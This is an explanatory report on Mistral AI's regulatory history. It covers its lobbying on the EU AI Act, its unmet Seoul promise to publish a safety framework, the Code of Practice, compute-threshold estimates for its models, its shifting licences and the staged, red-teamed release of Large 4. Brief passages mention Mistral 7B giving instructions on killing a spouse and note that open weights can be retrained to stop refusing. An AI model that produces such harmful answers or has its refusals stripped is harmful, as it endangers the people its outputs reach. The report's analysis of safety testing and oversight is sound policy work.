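| Tests and reduction of risks | All foundation models | A matter for application makers | Systemic-risk models only |
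| Open models | Same duties as closed ones | No duties | Exempt from two duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Training data | Checks for bias, and a summary of copyrighted material | No forced disclosure of trade secrets | Copyright policy and a public summary |

The Act regulates models themselves, which Mistral had opposed, but in practice the company got most of what it needed. Corporate Europe Observatory noted in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold for the duties to test for and reduce risks, so those duties did not then apply to any Mistral model. Mensch told *Le Monde* that "in its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us," and Aleph Alpha's founder called it "fine".

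Critics thought the Act's rules for foundation models were too weak. A December Verfassungsblog article that opened with the release of Mixtral said the Act should have required cybersecurity, red-teaming against illegal content, and content moderation for every such model, among other measures. The Act does not require providers to test or correct a lower-tier model after a failure like the one outsiders found in Mistral 7B that autumn, when it explained how to kill a spouse.

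O still objects to the threshold and told the French hearing that it "makes no sense". He argued that a weather service studying clouds or a company making videos of cats could cross the threshold without endangering anyone, while a weaker model aimed at children could do harm. He worried most about small companies and expected powerful models to become easier to train.

Computing power is a crude guide to danger, but a developer can count operations before release, when nobody yet knows what people will do with the model. Most of the small companies O has in mind also fall below the threshold. A start-up with ten employees and little funding cannot spend €17 million on one training run, though Mistral could have with its €105 million seed round. O also told the hearing that developers above the threshold have to ask for authorisation, but the Act requires them to notify the Commission, which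 is a lighter duty.

At the same hearing, O repeated a version of Mensch's argument that no law regulates hammers, although the law forbids hitting people with them. The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. She was talking about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, so her answer applies less well to a model that only responds to requests.

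### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, less than three months after the political agreement, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million and began offering Mistral's models through its cloud service. The investment was only about 4 per cent of what Mistral had raised in December, but the deal embarrassed the politicians who had defended the company as Europe's alternative to American technology.

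The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already under way during the negotiations on the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, he wrote that many people involved had noticed the lobbying by Microsoft, Google and other large companies fade towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members of the European Parliament asked two commissioners to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of lobbying transparency rules.

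Part of this was true. Bertuzzi (2024) wrote in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said the talks had taken "some months of work". The announcement came 11 weeks after the December agreement, so if the talks lasted three months or more, they must have begun while Mistral was still lobbying. Bertuzzi reported the overlap as a fact.

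The overlap between Mistral's lobbying and its talks with Microsoft doesn't show that Microsoft directed or paid for the lobbying, and no published evidence does. Mensch had been arguing publicly since early October that responsibility for safety lay with application makers, and Mistral had its own reasons to want light rules. The more serious question is whether officials should have known about the talks. A government protecting Mistral from American dominance might have weighed its arguments differently if it had known the company was negotiating with Microsoft.

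The Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law, which is separate from lobbying. Britain's competition authority also reviewed the partnership and decided in May 2024 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation.

### The appeal for a delay

By March 2025 Mensch sounded fairly relaxed about the Act. He thought it was premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state", and he named Europe's fragmented market as a bigger problem, according to *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

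Four months later Mistral signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) lists the company among the signatories, who wanted reasonable time to comply and further simplification. Mistral could find the law workable and still have some reason to want more time, because the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August and the EU had not yet published the Code of Practice meant to explain how to meet them. The Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if such tools were late.

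The Commission rejected the appeal, according to the French AI news site ActuIA, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on time. The signatories later got part of what they wanted. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Those duties regulate uses of AI, which Mistral had said in 2023 was the right kind of regulation. O, who no longer speaks for Mistral, told the French hearing that he regretted the delay. He thought the rules should apply to AI for children, even though they would not help his own business.

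### What Mistral asks for now

Mistral used to campaign mainly against the rules on models. In its 2026 policy playbook, *European AI*, it now asks the EU to clarify what developers must document, define the thresholds for systemic risk, and finish technical standards before the rules that depend on them apply. It also wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The Act already sets a numerical threshold for systemic risk, so Mistral presumably wants more certainty about how the Commission will apply it.

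Mensch's complaint has also shifted from the Act itself to its overlap with other laws. He told French MPs in May 2026 that the data protection law, the copyright rules and the AI Act all cover data from the internet but are not fully consistent, and that 27 national authorities enforce them, some more strictly than others. Mistral's compliance team has five people, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He called this tedious but manageable for a company of 1,000 employees, and said it would frighten a new founder. He also argued that regulation favours the large American companies, which can absorb the cost and have far more lobbyists in Brussels.

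His figures support the first half of that argument better than the second. Five people are half a per cent of Mistral's staff, so the rules have not been a heavy burden on the company. Chatelain made a similar point when she told O she was delighted that the Act had not stopped Mistral from growing. O replied that Mistral had started before the Act and that the real question was whether anyone could have founded it afterwards, which can't be judged from Mistral's own success.

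Most of the company's current requests concern money, contracts and electricity. It wants governments to prefer European-controlled suppliers when buying technology in strategic sectors. It also wants a definition of "sovereign cloud" that excludes local subsidiaries of foreign companies. Mensch discussed competing with the big cloud providers and access to electricity and good data when he met the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, on 24 February 2026, according to Comte and Crofts (2026).

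The playbook also proposes requiring AI providers with more than €500 million in annual revenue to submit independently verified life-cycle assessments of their systems before they can win public contracts. The rule would cover Mistral too if it met its revenue target, but its 2025 study of Large 2 gives it a head start. In 2023 the Parliament wanted to require developers to reduce the environmental impact of their models, as part of the text that Mistral opposed.

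## What has Mistral promised or been required to publish on safety?

In May 2024, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Such a framework explains which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. No such document from Mistral is publicly known. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also imposed duties, but the strictest apply only to models with systemic risk, and Mistral has not said whether any of its models qualify.

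### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Mistral, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Meta (The Star, *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit*, 2024).

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples. It also had to describe how the company would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if it failed. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model at all.

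A developer might decide, for example, that no model should be able to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. It would test for this before release, add safeguards if the model came close, and test again. If the safeguards didn't work, it would not release the model.

These thresholds matter more for an open-weight developer, which can't restrict a model once people have downloaded it. Publishing a model does not break the commitments, though, because they ask companies to protect only "unreleased" weights.

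The signatories also promised to use outside red-teamers, to publicly report their models' limitations and inappropriate uses, and to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In 2025, Stanford's transparency researchers found that Mistral's terms forbade customers to test its products for vulnerabilities, which conflicted with the last promise.

### What became of the promise

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, checked whether the signatories had kept their promise just after the Paris summit. Ten of the 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of it, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a reprinted press release. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

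Some of the companies that missed the deadline published frameworks later. A November 2025 copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists published frameworks for ten of the original 16 companies. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices. The other four had published no such document: Mistral, the American company Inflection AI, China's Zhipu, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

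METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from June 2026, lists 12 companies with published policies, and Mistral isn't one of them. METR had probably not updated the list for some months, since it still described OpenAI's policy as a beta version. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also counts 12. Both sources could miss a framework that Mistral published in 2026, but none is publicly known.

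The companies promised a framework by a fixed date, whether or not they had a "frontier" model by then, defined as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced. Mistral could argue that the promise never applied to it, because the commitments cover only frontier models and its own were behind the best American ones when the deadline passed. Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells mainly to businesses, published a framework, as did the Korean internet company Naver and the small American start-up Magic.

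A safety framework doesn't guarantee much. The Midas Project found the thresholds in published frameworks vague, and a company could write a vague one in a few weeks. But even a vague framework would tell people which abilities Mistral tests for before it publishes weights. Without one, they can't know whether any test result would stop a release.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is a voluntary EU code that model providers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

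Mistral signed the whole of the European Commission's AI Code, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Mistral was among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), and the Commission still listed it in September 2026. Signatories get more predictable supervision because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

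Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form for each model. The form covers the model's design, intended uses, training method, data sources, computing power and energy use, and publishing it is optional. The company keeps the form for at least ten years, gives it to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) on request, and has 14 days to answer requests from businesses building on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

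The copyright chapter requires a written policy and a contact point for complaints. Web crawlers that collect training data must not bypass paywalls and must respect robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. Newspapers that block crawlers this way now have a promise from Mistral that they lacked in 2023, although they still can't check whether Mistral keeps it.

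One of the two documents the safety chapter requires is a safety framework for the whole company. In it, the company must set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and describe the safeguards it would use at each level. It must also estimate when its future models will pass the highest level reached so far and state who is responsible for what. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

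The model report covers a single model and explains why the company considers its risks acceptable, with the tests and safeguards to support that judgement. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every report must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system
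- offensive cyber abilities
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they have to choose in advance. CSET considers this an improvement on current practice because a company can't quietly loosen its limits when a test result threatens to delay a launch. It is much more critical of the secrecy, since companies have to publish summaries only if a model may be riskier than those already on the EU market, and then only as far as publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risk.

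| | Seoul commitments | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Systemic-risk models |
| Documents | A safety framework | A safety framework, and a report on each model |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | February 2025 | Before a model goes on the market |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | Fines under the AI Act |

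Mistral could therefore comply fully with the Code and still break its Seoul promise to publish a framework. It may have given the AI Office a framework that nobody else has seen.

The safety chapter is harder to comply with for open-weight models. Its safeguards include filters, continuous monitoring and withdrawal from the market, which a company cannot apply to a copy on someone else's computer. A convincing report on an open-weight model would have to show that the risks stay acceptable after someone has trained the model to stop refusing requests. The chapter also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access and not to take legal action against those who test in good faith, so Mistral's ban on vulnerability testing would need an exception.

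### Which duties apply to Mistral's models?

Mistral released everything from Mistral 7B to Medium 3 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to make those models comply with the EU AI Act. Large 3 and Large 4 had to comply from their release. Both need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, whatever their licence.

Mistral must document its models for the authorities and for companies building on them unless the open-source exemption applies. Large 3 has an Apache 2.0 licence, so it should qualify for the exemption if it is below the threshold for systemic risk.

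Large 4 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. According to News.at, an Austrian news site, people may retrain the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. The Act reserves the exemption for licences that let people access, use, modify and distribute a model, and a hosting company that must first negotiate a contract is not free to use it. The Commission's guidelines appear to support this reading, since under them a requirement to buy a separate licence for particular uses is a reason to refuse the exemption. No authority or court has publicly ruled on Mistral's licence.

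If Mistral lost the exemption, it would have to document where Large 4's training data came from and how much computing power and energy the training used, and give this to the AI Office on request. Mistral has mostly kept this information private, and the documentation would not necessarily become public.

### Has any model crossed the threshold?

The Act's threshold is 10^25 operations. Mistral has published no operation count for any of its models, so outsiders have to estimate:

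operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Mistral has disclosed the number of chips, 3,000 H200s for Large 3 and 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4, the latter in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*. Everything else here is an assumption:

- An H200 performs at most 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and a Grace Blackwell chip 2.5 × 10^15.
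- Utilisation is one third.
- Every chip works on the model for the whole period.
- Training lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Mistral has not given a duration for either model.

For Large 3, the calculation is 3,000 × 10^15 × 1/3 × 7.8 million, or about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is a little under the threshold.

| Estimate | Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, all chips | 1.0 × 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^18 |
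| Operations in 90 days | 7.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Days needed to reach 10^25 | 116 | 37 |

The result depends heavily on utilisation. At 20 per cent, Large 4 would need 61 days to reach the threshold and Large 3 would need 193. At 50 per cent, they would need 24 and 77 days. If Mistral used an 8-bit format for much of the training, the chips could perform up to twice as many operations, which could halve these times.

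These estimates show what the chips could have done. Training compute can also be estimated from the model, at roughly six operations for each active weight and each token of text. Large 3 uses 41 billion of its weights for each token, so it would reach 10^25 operations after about 41 trillion tokens. Large 4 uses about 49 billion and would reach it after about 34 trillion. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to train V3, a 2024 model with a design similar to Large 3's. With that much text, Large 3 would have needed about 3.6 × 10^24 operations and Large 4 about 4.4 × 10^24, both less than half the threshold.

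Large 4's long reinforcement learning stage also counts towards the total. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral as saying that this run was "still in flight" when the preview came out on 6 October 2026. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). If all 3,800 chips worked at the assumed rate, those three weeks would have added 5.7 × 10^24 operations. The true figure is probably lower, because much of reinforcement learning is spent generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

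Large 3 is therefore probably below the threshold, and Large 4 could be above or below it. An older model, Large 2, may also have crossed it. Large 2 uses all 123 billion of its weights for every token, so its training would have reached 10^25 operations after 13.6 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used. It came out in July 2024, so Mistral would have until August 2027 to make it comply.

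According to News.at, Mistral does not state in its documents how it has classified Large 4. When a provider above the threshold notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. Access through an API counts as putting a model on the market, so if Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, Mistral had to send the AI Office a report before the October preview, not just before it released the weights.

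### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, but the news site Euractiv had already reported the requests on the 26th. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

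One set of requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models against theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

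It is not publicly known whether Mistral received either set of questions. The Commission didn't name the recipients, and Mistral, like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, did not immediately answer when asked, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some providers had received no safety questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Mistral may have received none for that reason or because it had no systemic-risk model, or it may have received a letter and preferred not to discuss it. If Mistral has not published a training-data summary for Large 3, it would be an obvious candidate for the copyright questions.

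A request for information is not an accusation, and no finding against Mistral is publicly known. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it. The Commission can also test a model itself, order specific measures and, as a last resort, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of annual turnover. For Mistral, the maximum would be about €30 million if it met its revenue target for 2026, roughly one per cent of what it raised in September.

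*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that, by late November, the Commission's publicly known follow-up questions concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, after safety incidents at both companies that year. It also covered an open letter from three civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers, which pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much computing power a company used. For Large 4, that would mean comparing Mistral's own count of computing power with its data-centre records, which outsiders can't see.

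## Why did Mistral start to keep some models closed?

Mistral said it kept some models closed and put stricter licences on others to pay for research. It has changed its licences several times, and since 2023 it has offered models on six sets of terms, from Apache 2.0 to no download at all. The AI Act's open-source exemption depends on a model's licence.

| Model | Date | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
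| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral-medium | December 2023 | Mistral's servers | Closed |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Mistral's and Microsoft's servers | Closed |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Codestral | May 2024 | Weights | Non-production licence |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Weights | Research licence |
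| Ministral 3B | October 2024 | Mistral's servers | Closed |
| Small 3 | January 2025 | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Servers, or installation for a client | Closed |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Weights | Modified MIT licence |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Servers, then weights | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License |

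For less than three months, Mistral openly released every model it offered the public. When it wrote up Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, it was also opening a paid platform with three models. Willison noted at the time that two of them, "Mistral-tiny" and "Mistral-small", were Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Only paying customers could use the third, Mistral-medium, which the company claimed was competitive with GPT-4.

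In February 2024 Mistral added two more closed models, Mistral Large and an early Mistral Small. It didn't disclose their size, design or training methods, according to *Mistral enhances AI landscape in Europe with Microsoft partnership*.

### What the licences allow

Suppose a large insurer wants a model to summarise claims for its own staff, and a cloud company wants to run the same model and sell access to it.

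| Terms | Insurer, for its own staff | Cloud company, selling access |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Free | Free |
| Non-production licence (Codestral) | Testing only | Forbidden |
| Research licence (Large 2) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Modified MIT (Devstral 2) | Free only below a revenue limit | Free only below a revenue limit |
| Ecosystem licence (Large 4) | Free | Needs a separate licence |
| Closed | Pays for access | Needs an agreement with Mistral |

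Codestral was Mistral's first model built for writing code. Willison (2024), in *Codestral*, called its licence "extremely restrictive". The licence allowed testing, research and personal use, but nobody could supply the model to others in the course of business, even for free. ETCentric, citing TechCrunch, reported that the licence also banned companies' employees from using the model internally for business. The insurer's programmers could therefore have tested Codestral but not used it in their daily work.

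The research licence for Large 2 was stricter about trials. It excluded any test or proof of concept meant to generate revenue, along with employees' "daily tasks". It also covered the model's answers, so an employee couldn't run Large 2 at home and paste the summaries into a claims file. If someone broke the terms, Mistral could end their licence, and they then had to delete every copy. A company that wanted to use Large 2 commercially had to buy a licence, which Mistral could refuse to sell.

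Mistral released Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short permissive licence similar in effect to Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to the model to any company with worldwide revenue above $20 million in the previous month. The limit also applies to versions that other people have retrained, and to individuals whose employer exceeds it. Read literally, it stops a programmer at a large bank from using Devstral 2 for a hobby project. A smaller version, with 24 billion weights, had an ordinary Apache licence, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral launches powerful Devstral 2 coding model*.

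The model card for Medium 3.5 describes its modified MIT licence as having "exceptions for companies with large revenue". The revenue threshold may or may not be the same as Devstral 2's.

The licence for Large 4 has no revenue limit, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Any company that sells "Model as a Service" needs a separate licence, meaning one that gives outsiders access to the model through an API or hosted endpoint, with substantial control over what goes into it. A company that builds the model into a fixed feature of its own software doesn't need one. The insurer could therefore give its customers a button that summarises a letter without a separate licence. If it let them ask the model anything, the answer is less clear, because the licence doesn't define how much control is substantial.

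### A leaked customer model

Around 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model, miqu-1-70b, to Hugging Face, and someone posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Its prompt format matched Mistral's, and some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since the company was known for releasing models without explanation.

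Mensch confirmed on X a few days later that the model was Mistral's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access for the leak, and described the files as a watermarked and quantised copy of an old model. Quantising a model means storing its weights as less precise numbers so that it runs on weaker computers. Mistral had made the original by retraining Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

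He doesn't appear to have demanded that Hugging Face remove the files. A comment under his name on the model's page suggested that the uploader "might consider attribution", and the page was still up when VentureBeat published its article. This was probably sensible, because a takedown would not have reached existing copies, and engineers who admired Mistral for releasing models through magnet links would have disliked legal threats over a model it had already moved on from.

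The leak also revealed that Mistral had planned to sell unpublished models almost from the start. According to Mensch, Mistral finished the main training of the leaked model on the day it released Mistral 7B, a free model with 7 billion weights. The leaked model was much stronger, and Mistral was about to provide it to selected customers.

The leak also showed a weakness in how Mistral sells closed models. A bank that wants a model on its own machines has to receive the file, so the model stays closed only if everyone at the bank with access to the file is careful. A watermark may help Mistral identify which customer leaked a copy, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the copy.

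### Who pays for the training?

In February 2024, *Le Monde* asked Mensch whether Mistral was changing its business model. He replied that the free models were a way of distributing Mistral's work widely and "creating demand", and that selling the most powerful ones would "finance the costly research required for model development" (Davies, 2024, *France's Mistral AI releases ChatGPT rival and partners with Microsoft*).

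Renting the 3,000 chips used to train Large 3 would have cost about €13 million, at the €2 per chip-hour and 90 days assumed earlier. At launch, Mistral charged $1.50 per million tokens of answers. It would have had to sell roughly 10 trillion tokens to earn that back from answers alone, even if running the model had cost nothing. Salaries and failed experiments would add to the cost.

Large 3 has an Apache licence, so any cloud company can download it and sell access to it. Such a company has no training costs to recover, so it can charge less than Mistral for the same model.

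Mistral AI (2024) made a complaint of this kind when it introduced the non-production licence. It said it was happy to see partners build "high-margin products" with its models, but that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". The post didn't name the partners, but they probably included cloud hosts, because the new licence specifically banned hosted services and the Large 4 licence is aimed at the same businesses.

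Mistral had done something similar itself. Four months before the complaint, Mensch had revealed that Mistral's first product for selected customers was a retrained version of Meta's free model, Llama 2. The licence allowed most companies to use Llama 2 commercially, so Mistral was entitled to do this, just as its partners were entitled to build on Mixtral.

Venture investors outside Mistral thought the change was inevitable. Andreas Goeldi of the Swiss fund b2venture told Sifted (*Mistral's deal with Microsoft is causing controversy*, 2024) that making money from open source is always relatively hard and that Mistral "had to find a way to monetise it more". By then Mistral had raised about €490 million, and its investors presumably expected substantial revenue. No published evidence shows that they asked the company to close any particular model.

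The agreement with Microsoft gave Mistral two things it lacked: computing power for training and running its main models, and access to the companies that already bought Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's €15 million investment would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024).

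The deal can't be the original reason for closing models, because Mistral-medium came out 11 weeks before Mistral announced it and the leaked model was older still. Nor did selling through Microsoft require closed weights. Microsoft described its catalogue as containing both open-source and commercial models. But the agreement made a closed model much more valuable to Mistral, because Microsoft's customers could buy it from a supplier they already used, and nobody else could offer them the same model for less. (Whether the talks with Microsoft also influenced Mistral's lobbying on the AI Act is a separate dispute.)

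### Did safety play a part?

Mistral isn't known to have given safety as its reason for withholding any model. Mensch gave *Le Monde* a financial reason, and Mistral gave one when it announced the non-production licence. In that announcement, Mistral also called openness "a safeguard for the transparency and accountability" that AI needs, so by its own argument, closing a model makes it less safe.

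Mistral's choices don't fit well with the idea that it had unstated safety reasons. It kept Ministral 3B closed, although the model had only 3 billion weights and was among the least capable Mistral sold in late 2024. It let anyone download Large 2, which had 123 billion weights and could presumably do far more damage in the wrong hands. Mistral marketed Ministral 3B for phones and similar devices, so keeping it closed makes commercial sense if device makers were likely to pay for a small, efficient model.

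The research licence would also be a strange safety measure. It barred the insurer from using the model to summarise claims, but an anonymous person could download the weights after clicking to accept the terms, which a criminal would ignore.

Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights*, still current in 2025, is more direct about safety than the model cards. Mistral wrote there that the published models "are not tuned for safety", because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. The page covered every model with downloadable weights, including Large 2 and Pixtral Large. When a customer's employee leaked one of Mistral's models in January 2024, Mensch did not warn in his public comments about what it might do.

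The closest thing to an exception dates from October 2026. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral gives selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, access to a specialised variant of Large 4. The article doesn't report why, but safety may well be the reason, since limiting a cybersecurity model to known defenders would be a natural precaution. Mistral published the main model's weights even though it acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier.

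### "It is so over"

Many of Mistral's admirers felt betrayed in February 2024. Sifted quoted one user of an open-source Reddit forum who wrote "It is so over" and another who wrote "GREED". Gizmodo's *Move over OpenAI, Microsoft has new darling startup* compared the company to OpenAI, which had closed its models shortly before its own partnership with Microsoft.

Other critics were more concerned about Microsoft than about the licence. Yann Lechelle, a former head of the French cloud company Scaleway, called the deal "one large step for Mistral, one giant leap for Microsoft". He thought it showed that even a European AI company has to sell through the dominant American cloud providers, and strengthens them by doing so. Mistral had made a similar point in its 2023 investor pitch deck, warning that "an oligopoly is shaping up" and that all its major members were American.

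Mistral didn't respond to Sifted, but Mensch had already told *Le Monde* that it had offered its most powerful models commercially "from the outset". The leaked model and the launch of Mistral-medium only two and a half months after Mistral 7B both support his account. Sifted also accepted that Mistral had always been clear about having both open and commercial models. But the company had reportedly said in June 2023 that all its models would be open, and people who relied on that had a fair complaint.

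Three months after the Microsoft deal, Mistral promised to keep releasing models under Apache 2.0 alongside those under the new licence. It had released Mixtral 8x22B under Apache 2.0 in April, and later did the same with several smaller models, including Mistral Nemo and Pixtral 12B. But it restricted the models that companies were most likely to pay for, which was a real change for anyone who had hoped for a free European rival to GPT-4.

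### Back to open flagships

When Mistral AI released Small 3 in January 2025, it said it was renewing its commitment to Apache 2.0 for "general purpose models" and gradually moving away from the research licence. It would still sell commercial models with specialised abilities, such as code completion. Ten days earlier, China's DeepSeek had published R1, a free reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones, and Mistral praised it in the Small 3 announcement.

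The commitment didn't last long. In May 2025, Mistral released Medium 3, a general-purpose model, without downloadable weights. Its strongest model remained closed until December, when Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0. Large 3 was its first large model since Mixtral 8x22B that companies could download and use commercially without Mistral's permission.

Many observers attribute the reversal to Chinese competition. Mistral hasn't said so, but it had good reason to change course. A developer can charge for a closed model only if it is better or more convenient than what customers can get for free, and by late 2025 they could download strong models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Large 3 performed about as well as these in published benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*, and DeepSeek had released an improved version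 a day earlier. A closed Large 3 would therefore have been hard to sell on quality alone.

Large 4 was in a similar position. KIberblick reported that it scored 26 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 each, and the leading closed models, from Google and Anthropic, scored 59 and 58. If Mistral had kept Large 4 closed, it would have been charging for a model weaker than both the best closed models and the best free ones. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* compares the model mainly with Chinese open models and stresses that Mistral trained it from scratch in Europe.

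Mistral's European origin suggests another reason for reopening its models. The company increasingly sells independence from foreign suppliers, and customers who worry that a supplier could cut off access will value having the weights. heise's *Mistral AI* described Medium 3.5 as a model for customers who care more about European control of their data and being able to run the model themselves than about top benchmark scores. Such customers may still pay Mistral to install the model, train it on their documents or host it in a European data centre, such as the one near Paris for which Mistral borrowed $830 million. The free weights then advertise these services, much as Mensch had described in 2024, but Mistral now includes its strongest models.

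However, Mistral has not returned to its 2023 terms for its newest flagships. Medium 3.5's licence excludes some large companies and Large 4's restricts hosts, so Large 3 is the most recent flagship with an unrestricted licence. Chinese developers have started to add conditions too. According to KIberblick, Moonshot, maker of the open model Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement with hosts whose group revenue exceeds $20 million and asks companies with very large products to display the model's name. Mistral's hosting clause has no revenue threshold, so even a small European cloud company needs Mistral's permission to sell access to Large 4.

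## How was Mistral Large 4 released, and what had changed?

Mistral Large 4 seems to be the first open-weight model that Mistral gave to outside security testers before publishing the weights. The company opened a preview on its own servers on 6 October 2026, tested the model for about three weeks with security firms and governments, and put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, under the licence that restricts hosting companies. It also published a refusal rate for malicious cyber requests, whereas its model cards for Large 3 and Medium 3.5 had contained no refusal rates.

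### Three weeks of testing

During the preview, the public could use the model only over the internet. It ran in Mistral's own data centres, so the company had as much control over it as a developer has over a closed model. Mistral halved the price for the first two weeks, according to its *Changelog*, and invited users to send feedback through social media.

Mistral AI said it gave security firms, vetted partners and state authorities a version of Mistral Large 4 with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This was a sensible version to test, because anyone can retrain a model with published weights to stop refusing requests. In 2023, the refusal results Mistral published for its first model covered only tests with the safety prompt switched on.

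Mistral doesn't appear to have named the authorities or published a red-team report, so outsiders can't tell what the testers tried, what they found or what Mistral changed as a result. It did publish praise from some testers, including the American consulting firm Booz Allen, which reported that Large 4 matched other leading models at finding vulnerabilities in source code, at an attractive cost. Booz Allen was recommending the model to defenders, but the same ability would help an attacker.

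According to KIberblick, Mistral admits that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it has adjusted the model's safeguards in response. This is more candid than the model card for Large 3, which didn't list harmful output among the model's limitations.

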